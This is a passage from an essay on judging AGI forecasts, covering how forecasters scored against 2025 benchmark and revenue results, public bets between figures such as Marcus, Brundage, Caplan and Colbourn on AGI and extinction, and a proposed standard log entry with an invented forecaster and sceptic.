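The forecasters predicted most benchmark results well but underestimated revenue by almost half. This was partly because they started from an out-of-date figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. But many of them expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the true figure would have given only $19.2 billion, which was still too low. They were unusually bullish about AI, so general scepticism is unlikely to explain their low revenue forecast.

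Half of the forecasters expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2030. They predicted faster progress on benchmarks than the other half. The forecasters with later dates were slightly more accurate, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

So a year of results barely helped to decide between early and late dates. Epoch AI points out that people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about AGI, because some think the scores are weak evidence of how close it is. If two forecasters both predict 40% on FrontierMath, a result of 40.7% can't favour either one, even if their AGI dates are 20 years apart. The comparison also covered a narrow range of views. The AI Digest recruited its forecasters mostly through its newsletter and social media, and 90% of them expected machine intelligence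 of this kind by 2040, so many in the "late" group would count as early in most other groups.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, has tested a more mixed group over a longer period. It ran the 2022 tournament whose extinction estimates Narayanan and Kapoor cited, and in 2025 it checked the short-term forecasts. The participants had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the tournament's experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it in July 2025. But the institute found no clear relationship between how accurate participants' short-term forecasts were and how dangerous they thought AI would be over the century.

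The tournament's long-term disagreement was mainly about danger, so it can't show directly whether accurate forecasters expect AGI sooner. The institute has since started a panel that repeatedly asks the same experts new questions, which could make that comparison easier. For now, these results count most against sceptics who expected AGI late because they thought AI would progress slowly on tests like these. The benchmark results don't count against a sceptic who expected high scores but little practical use, though he has to explain the revenue.

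### Betting on AGI

To bet, two people must agree on the event, the deadline and who decides, and many public arguments about AGI never settle these terms. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (December 2024) sets out one of the most detailed bets on AGI so far, between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They chose ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

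If Brundage cared only about the money, he should accept these terms only if he thinks his chance of winning is at least 91% (20,000 / 22,000). Marcus should accept if he thinks Brundage's chance is below 91%. The terms therefore show that Brundage was very confident, but readers can infer little from them about Marcus's view, since he could have accepted them while giving AI an 80% chance. Both men warned readers about this. The 91% is also a loose estimate, because both promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

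Forecasters on Metaculus disagreed with Brundage. In January 2025, 54 of them gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. If Marcus wins, the result will support that forecast over one giving Brundage a 91% chance, by a ratio of about 9 to 1.

The bet is still open, and its result may not match what people mean by AGI. Four of the ten tasks require performance at the level of the most accomplished humans, such as writing Pulitzer-calibre books. Brundage could still lose if a company automated all its AI research in 2027 but the AI's novels and screenplays fell short of that standard and it made no Nobel-calibre discovery. To reduce the risk of an absurd verdict on a technicality, the bettors gave a panel of judges several months and broad discretion. This also makes the result harder to predict from the written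 rules.

Many offers never become bets. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk to bet on his claim about AGI by 2029. When Musk guessed in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, Marcus offered another bet in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and an investor proposed raising the stake to $10 million. Musk doesn't appear to have accepted either offer, so he lost no money when his forecast for 2025 failed. Not accepting is weak evidence about what he believes, since half a million dollars means little to him and he may not want to give a critic publicity.

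Bets can hold sceptics to account too. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a forum user called Remmelt stood to win $25,000 if the AI market crashed by the end of 2026 and to lose $5,000 if it didn't, a bet that makes sense only if the chance of a crash seems higher than about 17%. To count as a crash, at least two of three things had to happen: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter in which Nvidia sold less than $8.5 billion of data-centre products. OpenAI and Anthropic are both so far above their limits that Remmelt has almost certainly lost. The limits were so low that he could have lost even if there had been a severe slump. His loss is good evidence against an outright collapse by 2026, but not against the view that AGI is far away.

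Long deadlines weaken the incentive, because few people work hard on a forecast that pays out in ten years. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* suggests a series of two-year contracts that the bettors renew until the final date.

### Betting on the end of the world

An ordinary bet doesn't work if one side expects AI to kill everyone. The pessimist can't collect if he is right, because everyone will be dead, and he has to pay if he is wrong. Refusing the bet therefore shows nothing about his beliefs.

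The economist Bryan Caplan's solution is for the optimist to pay first. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), he gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will return $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan announced a second bet with the same deadline, with Greg Colbourn, who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction soon. Caplan paid $250 and expects $500 back.

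Colbourn had already made a larger bet in 2024. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Vasco Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000 plus inflation. Ignoring interest, the bet breaks even for someone who puts the chance of extinction by then at 50%. Grilo noted that Colbourn's median date was slightly after the deadline and concluded that Colbourn expected to lose a little money. Colbourn disagreed, because he expected his investments to more than double by then if the world survived.

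Several readers noticed that a prepaid bet is a loan that the borrower doesn't repay if everyone is dead, but the same is true of an ordinary loan. A pessimist should therefore borrow from whoever charges least, whether he puts the chance of extinction at 5% or 95%. At 10% interest, €10,000 grows to about €14,200 over the 44 months of the bet, and even at 15% it grows to only €16,700. Colbourn replied that banks refused him because his income was irregular, and that loans against his cryptocurrency put the collateral at risk. He also said he wanted to show how serious he was and to get money to PauseAI while it could still help.

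Both reasons are understandable, but they make the bet a poor measure of his probability. Some readers worried that if campaigners made bad bets for publicity, people would learn less from bets in general. Caplan has remarked that he has never met a pessimist who borrows heavily to enjoy the last years. This is also weak evidence of insincerity, because someone who gives extinction by 2030 a 50% chance still has an even chance of having to repay the debt.

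Trust also limits the size of these bets. The pessimist can't use the money if he sets aside enough to repay the optimist, who may never be repaid if he spends it. Grilo calculated that he needed to recover 60% of what Colbourn might owe him to beat the stock market, and he expected to recover 90%. Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000 but found it hard to give strangers a reliable guarantee of repayment. He had heard that a contract secured on his house would probably not be enforceable.

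Interim bets avoid most of this trouble. Suppose a forecaster who expects AGI soon gives a 70% chance that METR's next estimate of the speed-up at a leading company will be above a factor of two, and a sceptic gives 30%. They can each stake $1,000 at even odds, and each will expect to gain $400. The winner will be alive to collect, and neither has to trust the other for long. The loser may still forecast the same date for AGI, so before betting both should write down how much each result would change their date.

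### A log entry for "a substantial chance by 2027"

In November 2026 Mowshowitz wrote that there was "a substantial chance" of superintelligence in 2027. He was clearer than most people who use the phrase. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and said it would be surprising, though not shocking, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slowed AI down. That is nearly a complete forecast, but readers would still have to guess whether he meant 35% or 48%, and who would decide if the prediction had come true.

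A standard form would remove the guesswork. The entry below uses an invented forecaster, who made the same sort of claim about AGI in December 2026, and an invented sceptic, who accepts her definition and judges. The forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and the sceptic gives it 3%. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the outcome will favour the sceptic by 0.97 to 0.75, or about 1.3 to 1. If AGI does arrive, the outcome will favour the forecaster by 0.25 to 0.03, or about 8 to 1.

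| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "There is a substantial chance of AGI by 2027." This means a 25% chance by 31 December 2027, allowing for a possible slowdown. |
| Event | At least one company has an AI, released or not, that matches leading human experts on at least 95 of 100 tasks, at no greater cost. The judges draw the tasks at random from mental work in at least 20 professions. Each task takes an expert between a day and a month. |
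| Judges | The forecaster and the sceptic each choose one judge, and those two choose a third. By 30 June 2028 they rule on the best AI that existed at the deadline. If companies won't let them test unreleased models, they test public ones and mark a negative verdict as unconfirmed. They follow the same rules for later years. |
| Condition | A slowdown means that the leading company stops training its most capable models for at least three months, starting in 2027. The forecaster gives this a 20% chance. |
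| Advice | She wants a pause while the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 without a slowdown is at least 20%. She wants a registry of AI chips while the chance by the end of 2030 is at least 10%. |
| Next update | 30 June 2027, for the same event and the same years. Old entries stay in the log. |

The forecaster thinks 2027 is the most likely single year, and her median date is in 2029.

| AGI by the end of | Forecaster, if there is no slowdown | Forecaster, if there is a slowdown | Forecaster, overall | Sceptic, overall |
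|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 5% | 25% | 3% |
| 2028 | 50% | 10% | 42% | 7% |
| 2030 | 70% | 30% | 62% | 15% |
| 2035 | 85% | 70% | 82% | 35% |

She also says in advance how she will revise her forecast in response to two interim signs, one from METR's work and one from the real-world data that critics such as Naam prefer. For each sign, her possible later forecasts average 25% when weighted by the probability she gives each result. If the two signs conflict, she will explain how she combined them.

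| Latest published figure on 30 June 2027 | Chance of this result | Her new overall chance of AGI by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is 3 or more | 25% | 50% |
| METR's estimate is at least 1.5 but below 3 | 50% | 21% |
| METR's estimate is below 1.5 | 25% | 8% |
| OpenAI's agents succeed at 70% or more of its own four-to-eight-hour tasks | 40% | 37% |
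| OpenAI's agents succeed at less than 70% of them | 60% | 17% |
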